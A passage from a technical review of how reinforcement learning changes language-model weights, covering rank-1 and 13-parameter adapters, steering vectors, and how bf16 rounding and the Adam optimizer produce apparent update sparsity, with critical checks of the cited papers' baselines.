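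But in the updates that Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, one singular value stood out, while the many smaller ones together held almost all of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values). Full fine-tuning had therefore not found even an approximately low-rank solution.

This is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters because many different updates can earn the same reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a layer's output changes by a vector d when its input is x. Then any update ΔW with ΔW x = d earns the reward. One solution is dxᵀ/‖x‖², which has rank 1. Adding any matrix N with Nx = 0 gives another, and N can have a rank in the thousands. A real model has to respond well to many inputs, which rules out more updates, but a rank-1 solution can still exist even if ordinary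 training reaches a different one.

Full fine-tuning may not produce a low-rank update even when one would be enough. Ye and colleagues show that the gradient from a single token is a rank-1 matrix, the product of an error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input for that token. A batch adds up these matrices for many tokens with different inputs. The sum can have a high rank even if most of its directions hardly affect the reward, and a rank-1 adapter cannot make those extra changes.

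### How much the largest direction can do alone

Researchers can also look for a low-rank solution inside a finished full update. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that were fully fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They kept only the largest rank-1 component of each matrix's update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. The resulting models had, on average, 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. A Qwen3-4B model trained by playing poker against itself won 65% of its test games, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

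The 99% figure is a share of final accuracy, not of the improvement. Qwen3-8B had 87% of its final MATH-500 accuracy after a tenth of its DAPO training, so part of that 99% was there from the start. But most of the improvement still survives, because a 1% shortfall on that test would be about 0.8 points, and the model gained more than 10 points in the rest of the run.

The enlargement is more important. For the DAPO run, the largest direction made up 19.3% of the norm of the update, or about 4% of its energy, so Cai and colleagues had to multiply it by about five. Ye and colleagues say the rank-1 part would be too small to have an effect without this scaling. The experiment shows that moving far enough in one direction can reproduce the gain, but not that this direction produced the gain in the original model, where it was only a fifth as large. Several other large directions also improved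 reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues tested them individually.

The same procedure failed for SFT. The rank-1 version of an SFT model kept only 2.5% of its MATH-500 accuracy, and keeping 90% of the directions restored only 47%. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that low-rank structure is distinctive of reinforcement learning. However, the average SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and its largest direction had to be multiplied by 13. Enlarging one direction that much may have broken the model, since the result was far worse than the base model, which solved 62% of the problems after 5% of its DAPO training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports fairer evidence of a difference, which is that Biderman and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the variance of a full SFT update.

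Cai and colleagues also report that the largest direction changes almost linearly during training, so early checkpoints can be used to predict later ones. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found that this pattern is less general. They used ten checkpoints to forecast the next five, and for over half of the parameter updates, the linear forecast was worse than guessing the average. They did find that the largest direction's share of the update grew early in training, and that this direction became more dominant with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

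A trained rank-1 adapter doesn't reproduce this largest direction. Ye and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and found that its similarity to the rank-1 part of the full update was close to zero. Its output vector b was somewhat aligned with u₁, but its input vector a was less aligned with v₁. For rank-1 matrices, the overall similarity is the product of these two alignments, so a poor match on the input side is enough to bring it close to zero.

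In another experiment, Ye and colleagues paused GRPO every ten steps, replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled rank-1 part, and resumed training. They tested this with a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on GSM8K. Rewards on the training problems were clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They conclude that much of the discarded part of the update improves the score on training problems without helping on new ones.

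The discarded directions may still matter for other abilities. When Ye and colleagues reduced a 32B Qwen model's update to rank 1 after training, its score fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on instruction following and from 86.5% to 83.4% on general knowledge. Most of the other models they tested also lost some general ability. They infer that the smaller directions help preserve the model's existing knowledge. Enlarging the remaining direction could also be responsible, since it pushes the model several times further along that direction than training did. Running the same general tests on an adapter trained at rank 1 from the start would help separate these explanations, because that adapter needs no enlargement.

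## Training a handful of parameters

Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8B model has nearly three million trainable parameters, because its thin matrices must be as long as the weight matrices are wide. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA, a method that can train as few as one parameter. They reported that training 13 parameters brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. This could be a large improvement or none at all, because published scores for the model before this training range from 76% to 91.6%.

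### From millions of numbers to one

TinyLoRA builds on *LoRA-XS* (2024), a method that takes its thin matrices from the model instead of learning them. LoRA-XS applies singular value decomposition to the weight matrix W itself, keeps the r largest directions, freezes them, and trains only a small matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

V and U hold the r input and output directions with the largest singular values, and Σ holds those values. For an input x, Vᵀx gives r numbers, one for each input direction. R mixes these numbers, Σ scales them, and U turns the result into a change in the layer's output. The adapter can therefore only recombine directions that W already uses heavily. R has r² entries regardless of the size of W, so the minimum is one number per matrix, at r = 1. Llama-3 70B has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so its minimum is 560 numbers in total.

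TinyLoRA goes lower by building R from fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_kP_k.

Each P is an r × r matrix that is drawn once and never changed. Training adjusts only the vector v = (v₁, …, v_k). Suppose r is 2, k is 1, and P₁ has rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8). Setting v₁ to 0.1 gives an R with rows (0.05, −0.12) and (0.03, 0.08), and doubling v₁ doubles every entry. In this example, training can only move the weight matrix back and forth along a line that was fixed before training began.

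Several matrices can also share one v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 196 adapted matrices, so using one number per matrix takes 196 numbers. The 13 in the title is consistent with sharing each number among up to 16 matrices, since 196/16 is 12.25, which rounds up to 13. The same calculation gives 16 for the 3B model, which matches the size of its smallest adapter in the results. Even if all the matrices share one number, changing it can change nearly all of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in them.

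In Morris and colleagues' experiments on 3B models, raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little, but higher values hurt, possibly because the extra frozen directions make v harder to optimize. Sharing numbers between matrices at similar depths worked better than sharing them between matrices of the same type.

### Results with 13 parameters and more

For the GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for three passes through the training set. They sampled four responses per problem, rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, and used no KL penalty. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over three random seeds.

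GRPO raised the score from a stated baseline of 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. A single parameter added about 4 points. SFT reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. This fits the paper's hypothesis that rewards give a cleaner signal than written solutions. Still, SFT gained 7 points with 13 parameters, almost half of GRPO's gain.

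The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the text. GRPO trained on the model's own responses, whereas SFT used solutions from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on a model's own outputs might behave differently. The imitation experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that it would. Their small adapter, also a TinyLoRA, was trained to imitate an already trained adapter token by token on responses that the small adapter had generated. After the same number of steps, its training reward was on average 10% higher than that of a TinyLoRA trained directly on rewards. A tiny adapter can evidently use a dense signal on text it generated itself, so the weak SFT results may be due more to the source of the text than to the number of bits in it.

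In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 of the harder competition problems and tested on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, and three other sets. The last column of the table below gives each adapter's gain in average score as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Trainable parameters | Six-test average (%) | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | – |
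| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| | All | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2 | – |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | All | 59.5 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | All | 48.0 | 100% |

The math-specialized model had the most to gain, but with 196 parameters it recovered the smallest share of its possible gain, 29%. Doubling the number of parameters raised that share to 70%, and a further sixteenfold increase added almost nothing. Capacity alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, so the 196-parameter run may have trained badly.

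### Which untrained score to subtract

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before further training as 76% in the text and 88.2% in the table. Neither figure matches the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 91.6% for the Instruct model and 85.4% for its base model.

The 88.2% comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied GRPO to ten base models. Morris and colleagues credit that paper for their untrained and fully trained rows. They label these two rows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the scores match that paper's rows for the *base* model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all six tests.

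If the small adapters were trained on the Instruct model, the shares of 66% and 87% compare two different starting points and include whatever the developers' post-training contributed. The MATH scores suggest that this happened. The model solved 74.6% of MATH-500 with 13 trained parameters, and the developers report 75.5% on MATH for the Instruct model without the adapters. If the label is wrong and the adapters were trained on the base model, the shares remain valid.

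A replication makes the second possibility less likely. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained the base model with 16 parameters and got only 67.7% on MATH-500, though they allowed shorter responses. On Instruct models, training up to four parameters produced gains they could not distinguish from noise, and even an ordinary LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH-500.

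| Untrained model | Source | GSM8K (%) | Gain if 13 parameters reach 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-Instruct | Morris and colleagues, text | 76 | +15 |
| 7B-Instruct as labelled | Morris and colleagues, table | 88.2 | +2.8 |
| 7B-Instruct | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 91.6 | −0.6 |
| 7B base | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 85.4 | +5.6 |

The 3B model has the same problem. Morris and colleagues list its score as 76.0% before training and 87.0% after full fine-tuning, but the model's developers report 86.7% with no further training. In a test of number formats on the same model, Morris and colleagues also describe 70% as an improvement of more than ten points, which implies an untrained score below 60%.

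Differences this large can arise from the prompt, the decoding method, the length limit, or the rule for extracting the final answer from a response. A model that solves a problem but writes the result in an unexpected form fails an exact-match test. The 15-point gain can therefore be real within its own setup but consist largely of learning to answer in the way that setup rewards. The 95% with 120 parameters is harder to explain this way, since it is 3.4 points above even the developers' figure. The 29% share of the full gain, for the math-specialized model, is more trustworthy than the 66% share because its label matches the model that Zeng and colleagues trained.

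### What 208 bits leave out

The adapter's thirteen bf16 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The GSM8K run used about 7,500 problems, with four responses per problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 rollouts. Each rollout received a pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most one bit, so the run provided at most 90,000 bits of reward. At a pass rate of 90%, each reward averages 0.47 bits, so the total would be closer to 42,000 bits, still about 200 times what the adapter can store.

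This limit is much tighter than the one from counting rewards. Given the base model and the random matrices, the 13 numbers completely determine the trained model, so training can have stored at most 208 bits of information about the correct answers. An answer between 1 and 100 takes up to 6.6 bits, so the adapter could have memorized about 31 such answers out of 7,500. Memorizing the training set therefore cannot account for a gain on new problems.

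Like the reward bits, though, the 208 bits specify the trained model only to someone who already has the base model, which takes up about 15 gigabytes. That person also needs the random matrices, which a short seed can regenerate, and the singular vectors, which can be computed from the base model's weights.

The figure also leaves out the search that found the values. There are 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, too many to try. GRPO found a good one by generating 90,000 responses and computing gradients through the whole network. Morris and colleagues repeated this for seven learning rates and three seeds.

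Numerical precision may matter more during training than in the finished adapter. Morris and colleagues found that adapters with 32-bit parameters outperformed 16-bit ones, even when the 16-bit adapters had twice as many parameters in the same number of bytes. But Zhu and colleagues could round their finished adapters coarsely with little loss in performance.

### Model family, model size and the "style" explanation

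Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama hardly improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. That may be only a small gain, because the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 84.5% without further training. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining could explain the gap between families, for example if Qwen had seen similar problems before.

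They also found that larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their peak performance, and they predict that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks by changing just a handful of parameters. Part of this trend could come from the threshold. Qwen's developers report that, before this additional training, the Instruct models' GSM8K scores rise from 49.6% at 0.5B to 95.9% at 32B. If the threshold is 95% of peak accuracy, rather than 95% of the improvement, a model that starts at 95.9% passes it before training. A fairer test of the prediction would use problems that the large models mostly fail.

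Morris and colleagues theorize that training just 13 parameters can teach a model to solve math problems because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change. Learning to write longer solutions, for example, might take few parameters and is known to help. In their runs on competition problems, models with larger adapters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer responses. This is consistent with the theory, but Morris and colleagues did not test it by holding length fixed.

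### Mostly better sampling

Kulkarni and colleagues offer more specific evidence about what changes. They did 2,098 training runs on ten models, using a version of TinyLoRA in which all the matrices share the same numbers. They measured accuracy both with ordinary sampling, which GRPO uses during training, and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 64.9% on GSM8K with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding, so changing the decoding method alone raised accuracy by 23 points.

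| Trainable parameters (GRPO) | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 64.9% | 64.0% | 43.5% |
| 1 | −0.4 | +4.3 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| 4 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +0.8 | +6.9 |
| 16 | +0.5 | +12.7 | +3.7 | +14.3 |

Almost all of the gain was in the sampled scores, and the model's preferred answers on GSM8K hardly changed. The adapter probably sharpened the model's probabilities, so that sampling less often drew an unlikely token that derailed a solution. Sharpening plausibly requires very few parameters, since multiplying all of a model's next-token scores by a single number has that effect.

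On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 20.5 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. Training 256 parameters raised the sampled score by 16.9 points, which left it below the untrained model's greedy score. Training an ordinary LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised the sampled score by 28.5 points, to 8 points above that greedy score, so on this measure the larger adapter did more than sharpen the model's output distribution.

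Training up to four parameters improved models outside the Qwen family very little. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models gained at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. Much larger gains were possible, since full fine-tuning by Zeng and colleagues had raised Llama-3.1-8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0%.

The training problems may also have contributed to this poor result. Kulkarni and colleagues trained all their 7B and 8B models on the harder levels of MATH, and Llama solves only 5.4% of MATH-500 when sampled. At that rate, about 80% of groups of four rollouts would contain no correct answer and so give no gradient. Zeng and colleagues found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the model. The result is clear evidence that 4 parameters are not enough for every model and dataset, but weaker evidence about what Llama could do with easier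 problems.

Training so few parameters doesn't require gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also used Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting, measures how many of 256 problems the model solves, and fits a statistical model to the results to choose the next setting. On Qwen2.5-7B with four parameters, this raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO. Each trial returned one count between 0 and 256, or at most about 8 bits. A typical search of roughly 400 trials therefore received at most about 3,200 bits, whereas GRPO received about 100,000 verdicts. The advantage faded at eight parameters, and GRPO did better on MATH-500 with 64 or 256 parameters.

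### Adding a constant vector

Other researchers restricted the form of the update more than its size. As a language model processes a token, each layer reads a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. A steering vector s is a constant vector that is also added to the stream, changing it from h to h + s. Unlike the output of a LoRA adapter, which depends on the adapter's input, a steering vector is the same for every token and every problem. With one vector per layer, Qwen2.5-7B would need 28 × 3,584, or about 100,000, trainable numbers.

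*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors can match the reasoning performance of full reinforcement learning on standard math benchmarks. It interprets this as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills already latent in the model. The result is better evidence for that view than a low parameter count alone, because a steering vector is a constant and cannot by itself respond differently to different problems. Later layers can, though, and the same vector may trigger different computations in them depending on the context. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also treats steering vectors as amplifiers of existing computations, and traces which of the model's circuits they act through. The range of tasks, model sizes and training settings was narrow, so steering vectors might still fall short on tasks that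 need more capacity.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors. The vectors improved the rendering of legible text and a score that predicts which images people prefer by more than reinforcement learning on the model itself did.

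The researchers also fitted vectors to models that had already finished training, and compared them with LoRA adapters that had the same number of parameters. LoRA recovered detectably more of the gain from supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but not detectably more of the gain from reinforcement learning. Because the parameter counts matched, the difference lies in the kind of change each training method made. Adding the same vector for every input was enough to imitate reinforcement learning, but imitating supervised fine-tuning also required changes that depend on the input.

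## How many weights change, and how much of the sparsity is rounding

The experiments with tiny adapters limit in advance what training can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, yet many of a model's stored weights are exactly the same after reinforcement learning as before. Researchers call the share of identical weights the update sparsity. Anyone can compute it by downloading a model's weights from before and after training and comparing them entry by entry. The result depends heavily on how large a difference must be to count as a change, and on the number format used to store the weights.

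### Counting the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues made this comparison for ten published models trained with seven algorithms. These included PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and needs no checker. Training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86.0% even after thousands of training steps. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

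Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the updates were almost full rank. The normalization layers, which rescale the vectors passing between the matrices, were the exception and hardly changed. The researchers compared saved checkpoints from one run with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps of a solution. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% were different at the end.

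Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that change would be enough. They completed a full run, listed the weights that had changed, and repeated the run with all the others frozen. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%. Training therefore didn't have to update the other weights to reach these scores. This doesn't save compute, though, because the full run has to finish before the list exists.

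They also report that the restricted and full runs ended in nearly the same model, with 94.0% of weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the restricted run froze the weights that the full run left unchanged. If those made up 80% of the total, the two runs agreed on about 70% of the remaining weights for DPO and about half for PRIME. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that is a loose standard because many weights are close to 0.01, where neighboring bf16 values are only 0.00006 apart.

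Separate runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed about 37% of the weights. Of the weights that one run changed, the other also changed 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. A PRIME run and a DPO run differed in seed, data and algorithm, but the PRIME run still changed 59% of the weights that the DPO run changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

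The researchers attribute the sparsity mainly to the text used in training. SFT on a model's own correct responses left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, so the sparsity is not unique to training with rewards. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, a limit on the size of each gradient, made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%).

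### A stricter comparison

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance makes no difference for large weights, but it hides real changes in small ones. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bf16 can represent more than a hundred values in between.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Zhu, Alur and Kang) avoided the problem with a relative test that ignores differences below 0.1%. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.4%, so the test is the same as requiring the stored bits to be identical.

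The choice of test can matter a great deal. In the table below, the strict figures for the first four models come from Mukherjee and colleagues' check with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For the last two models, the strict figures come from Zhu and colleagues, and the loose ones come from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to combine trained models.

| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, strict test |
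|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Base-SFT | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

With the strict test, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left between 0.6% and 19% unchanged. In the cleanest comparison, two models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar performance in mathematics, but SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%.

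The longest reinforcement learning runs had the lowest sparsity. Two versions of Nvidia's ProRL, which trained a 1.5B model on mathematics, code, science and puzzles for more than 3,000 steps, left only 38.4% and 36.3% of the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues also found that sparsity fell steadily during PPO training in 1B and 4B models.

High sparsity is not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning either. With the looser tolerance, Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 46.5%.

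### How a 16-bit format hides small steps

bf16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. They are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.000122 apart between 1/64 and 1/32. Converting a weight to bf16 rounds it to the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them must move by more than half a spacing before the stored number changes. Half a spacing is between |w|/512 and |w|/256, depending on where the weight w lies between the two powers of two. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses |w|/256 as the approximate threshold.

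Suppose a weight is 0.02 and each training step moves it by 0.000003. The weight lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where half the spacing between stored values is 0.000061, so the stored number changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction. The approximate threshold, 0.02/256 = 0.000078, gives 26 steps.

The training software determines whether steps too small to change a bf16 weight are lost. If it keeps only bf16 weights, they are. Most software also keeps a 32-bit master copy, adds every step to it, and converts the result to bf16 whenever the model runs. The small steps then add up until the bf16 value changes. A weight that looks unchanged in the published bf16 model may therefore have changed in the master copy, which developers don't usually publish.

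Steps are about the same size for most weights because of the optimizer, Adam. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

Δw = −η m/√v,

where η is the learning rate. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Doubling all the gradients doubles both m and √v, so the step stays the same. A steady gradient gives a step of size η whether the gradient is large or small. With Adam's default settings, Miahi and Belilovsky prove that no step can exceed 10η.

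They used a learning rate η of 0.000003. A step of size η is then below |w|/256 for every weight with a magnitude above about 0.0008. In the five models they examined, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, 95% to 98% of the weights were above that magnitude.

Their measurements fit this explanation. They trained the five models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for 400 steps of GRPO on MATH. At each step about 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same, so a lack of gradient can't explain why most weights didn't change. Raising the learning rate made more weights change, but rates above roughly 0.000005 made training unstable. Developers generally use lower rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT, which probably explains part of the difference in sparsity between the two.

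### From one step to a whole run

Rounding explains why a single step changes so few weights, but not why so many are still unchanged after hundreds of steps. With a 32-bit master copy, a weight of 0.02 that kept moving in one direction would change its bf16 value after about 20 steps and then about every 40 steps. For most weights to stay the same, their updates must largely cancel out.

If each step went in a random direction, the typical distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the weight would need about 20², or 400, steps to change instead of 20. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is also common, it would need about 60 steps in one direction or 3,700 in random directions.

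*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of such cancellation by comparing each new gradient with Adam's running average of the earlier ones. In SFT the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so each new gradient was almost unrelated to the recent ones.

The same weights also often change at different steps. If every step changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 72% would be unchanged after 32 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found more than 97% unchanged over intervals of that length. Small weights easily move to a new bf16 value, and a weight whose master value is close to a rounding boundary can switch back and forth between two values.

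### Changing the precision or the optimizer

If rounding hides the changes, larger steps or a more precise number format should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues report that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough to push many steps over the rounding threshold. They describe this result only in words.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) observed that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although the model performs no better. The 32-bit format has 65,536 times as many values between consecutive powers of two as bf16. Its values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart, so a step of 0.000003 spans about 1,600 of them. Training that looks sparse in bf16 therefore changes nearly every weight in 32 bits, but the extra changes seem to contribute little to the result.

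The choice of optimizer has an even larger effect on how many weights change. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so weights with small gradients take small steps. Adam enlarges those steps by adjusting for each weight's usual gradient size. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same models with both optimizers, using a much higher learning rate for SGD. The scores below are averages over six tests with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the synthetic tasks.

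| Model and training data | Unchanged, Adam | Unchanged, SGD | Score, Adam | Score, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30% | 99.99% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09% | 99.94% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic tasks | 86.69% | 99.84% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

Adding a running average of the gradients to SGD left the sparsity as high as before. Keeping only Adam's division by √v gave a sparsity of about 86%, close to Adam's. The researchers infer that Adam's scaling raises many small steps above the rounding threshold.

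The SGD figures use the looser tolerance of 0.00001, which ignores the smallest possible change to any weight below about 0.002. Small steps can change these weights most easily, so the true sparsity may be lower. Even so, switching optimizers altered the measured number of changed weights by a factor of 80 to 900 with little difference in accuracy, so the count is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

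### Where the visible changes fall

Whether rounding erases an update depends on the size of the weight and the size of the update. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only makes visible a deeper pattern, in which the base model biases updates toward particular regions of the weights. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and variants of the training algorithm. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the layer they report, this overlap was about 0.58 for most matrices, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance.

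If two runs each change a random 60% of the weights, 36% of the weights change in both runs and 84% change in at least one, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.36/0.84, or 0.43. An overlap of 0.58 means that about 44% of the weights changed in both, which is modestly more than the 36% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place, and Llama and Mistral models had similar ones.

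Some of this overlap could still come from rounding. The same weights were small at the start of all five runs, and small weights are the easiest to change in bf16. The chance figure doesn't correct for this, because it is the overlap expected if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with their three-gate theory. The gates are a limit on how far each step moves the model's outputs, the structure of the pretrained weights, and bf16 rounding.

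The limit on output change, which they call the KL anchor, comes from training on the model's own responses. One step only reweights those responses, so it doesn't pull the model toward distant text. Clipping keeps the change small even without an explicit KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the new and old outputs is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to each possible change. If a step has a KL divergence of at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ).

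The second gate, model geometry, concerns where such a short step goes. A pretrained matrix acts much more strongly along some directions than others. These principal directions are the ones with the largest singular values σ. A small update cannot turn them far. If θ is the largest angle by which the top k directions turn, then

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1}),

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. With an update of 0.01 and a gap of 1 between the two singular values, the angle is at most 0.6 degrees. Zhu and colleagues argue that the step will mostly follow directions in which the outputs are less sensitive, away from the principal ones. Rounding then hides the many changes that remain too small.

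These formulas don't prove the whole theory. They apply to any sufficiently small step, including one of SFT, and they limit the effect of one step rather than thousands. They show that the update cannot disturb the principal directions much, but the claim that it avoids them rests on experiments.

### Evidence that updates avoid the principal directions

In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT changed both far more. The same held for models trained as agents and for models trained on human preferences. But the size of the update may explain much of this difference. SFT updates can be far larger, as in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, and a larger update can rotate the directions further.

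In a second test, on individual weights, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix using only its largest singular directions and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were small to begin with. Rounding is again a simpler explanation, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger update to change its bf16 value.

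Freezing part of the model gives more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model several times, each time letting only some of the weights in its matrices change. The table gives the mean score on MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and AMC 2023, an easier competition.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Mean score, 320 steps | Mean score, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
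| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 57.0% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score both times, as the theory predicts. It scored about 1.6 points below training only the non-principal weights, so the principal weights were less effective to train but far from useless. Rounding may also have slowed training on the principal weights, since large weights need more steps before their bf16 values change. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights throughout would remove this complication.

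Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern depends on the structure of the pretrained weights. They rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in one of the two they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units within the layer. They made compensating changes to keep the model's outputs exactly the same. In these two layers, the positions of the weights that training changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high.

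This confirms that the positions depend on how the pretrained model's weights are represented, not just on the task or the architecture. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why, because some loss of overlap would be expected under almost any explanation. A rotation replaces each entry with a mixture of others, so it also changes which entries are small. Reordering the heads moves a weight to a new position, so even if training changed the same weight as before, it could count as a mismatch.

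### PiSSA and the limits of the theory

The theory predicts that LoRA variants like PiSSA would not help in reinforcement learning. PiSSA fills A and B with the principal directions of the pretrained matrix and freezes the rest, so training begins by adjusting the strongest part of the matrix. According to Zhu and colleagues, Thinking Machines expected such variants to improve on LoRA.

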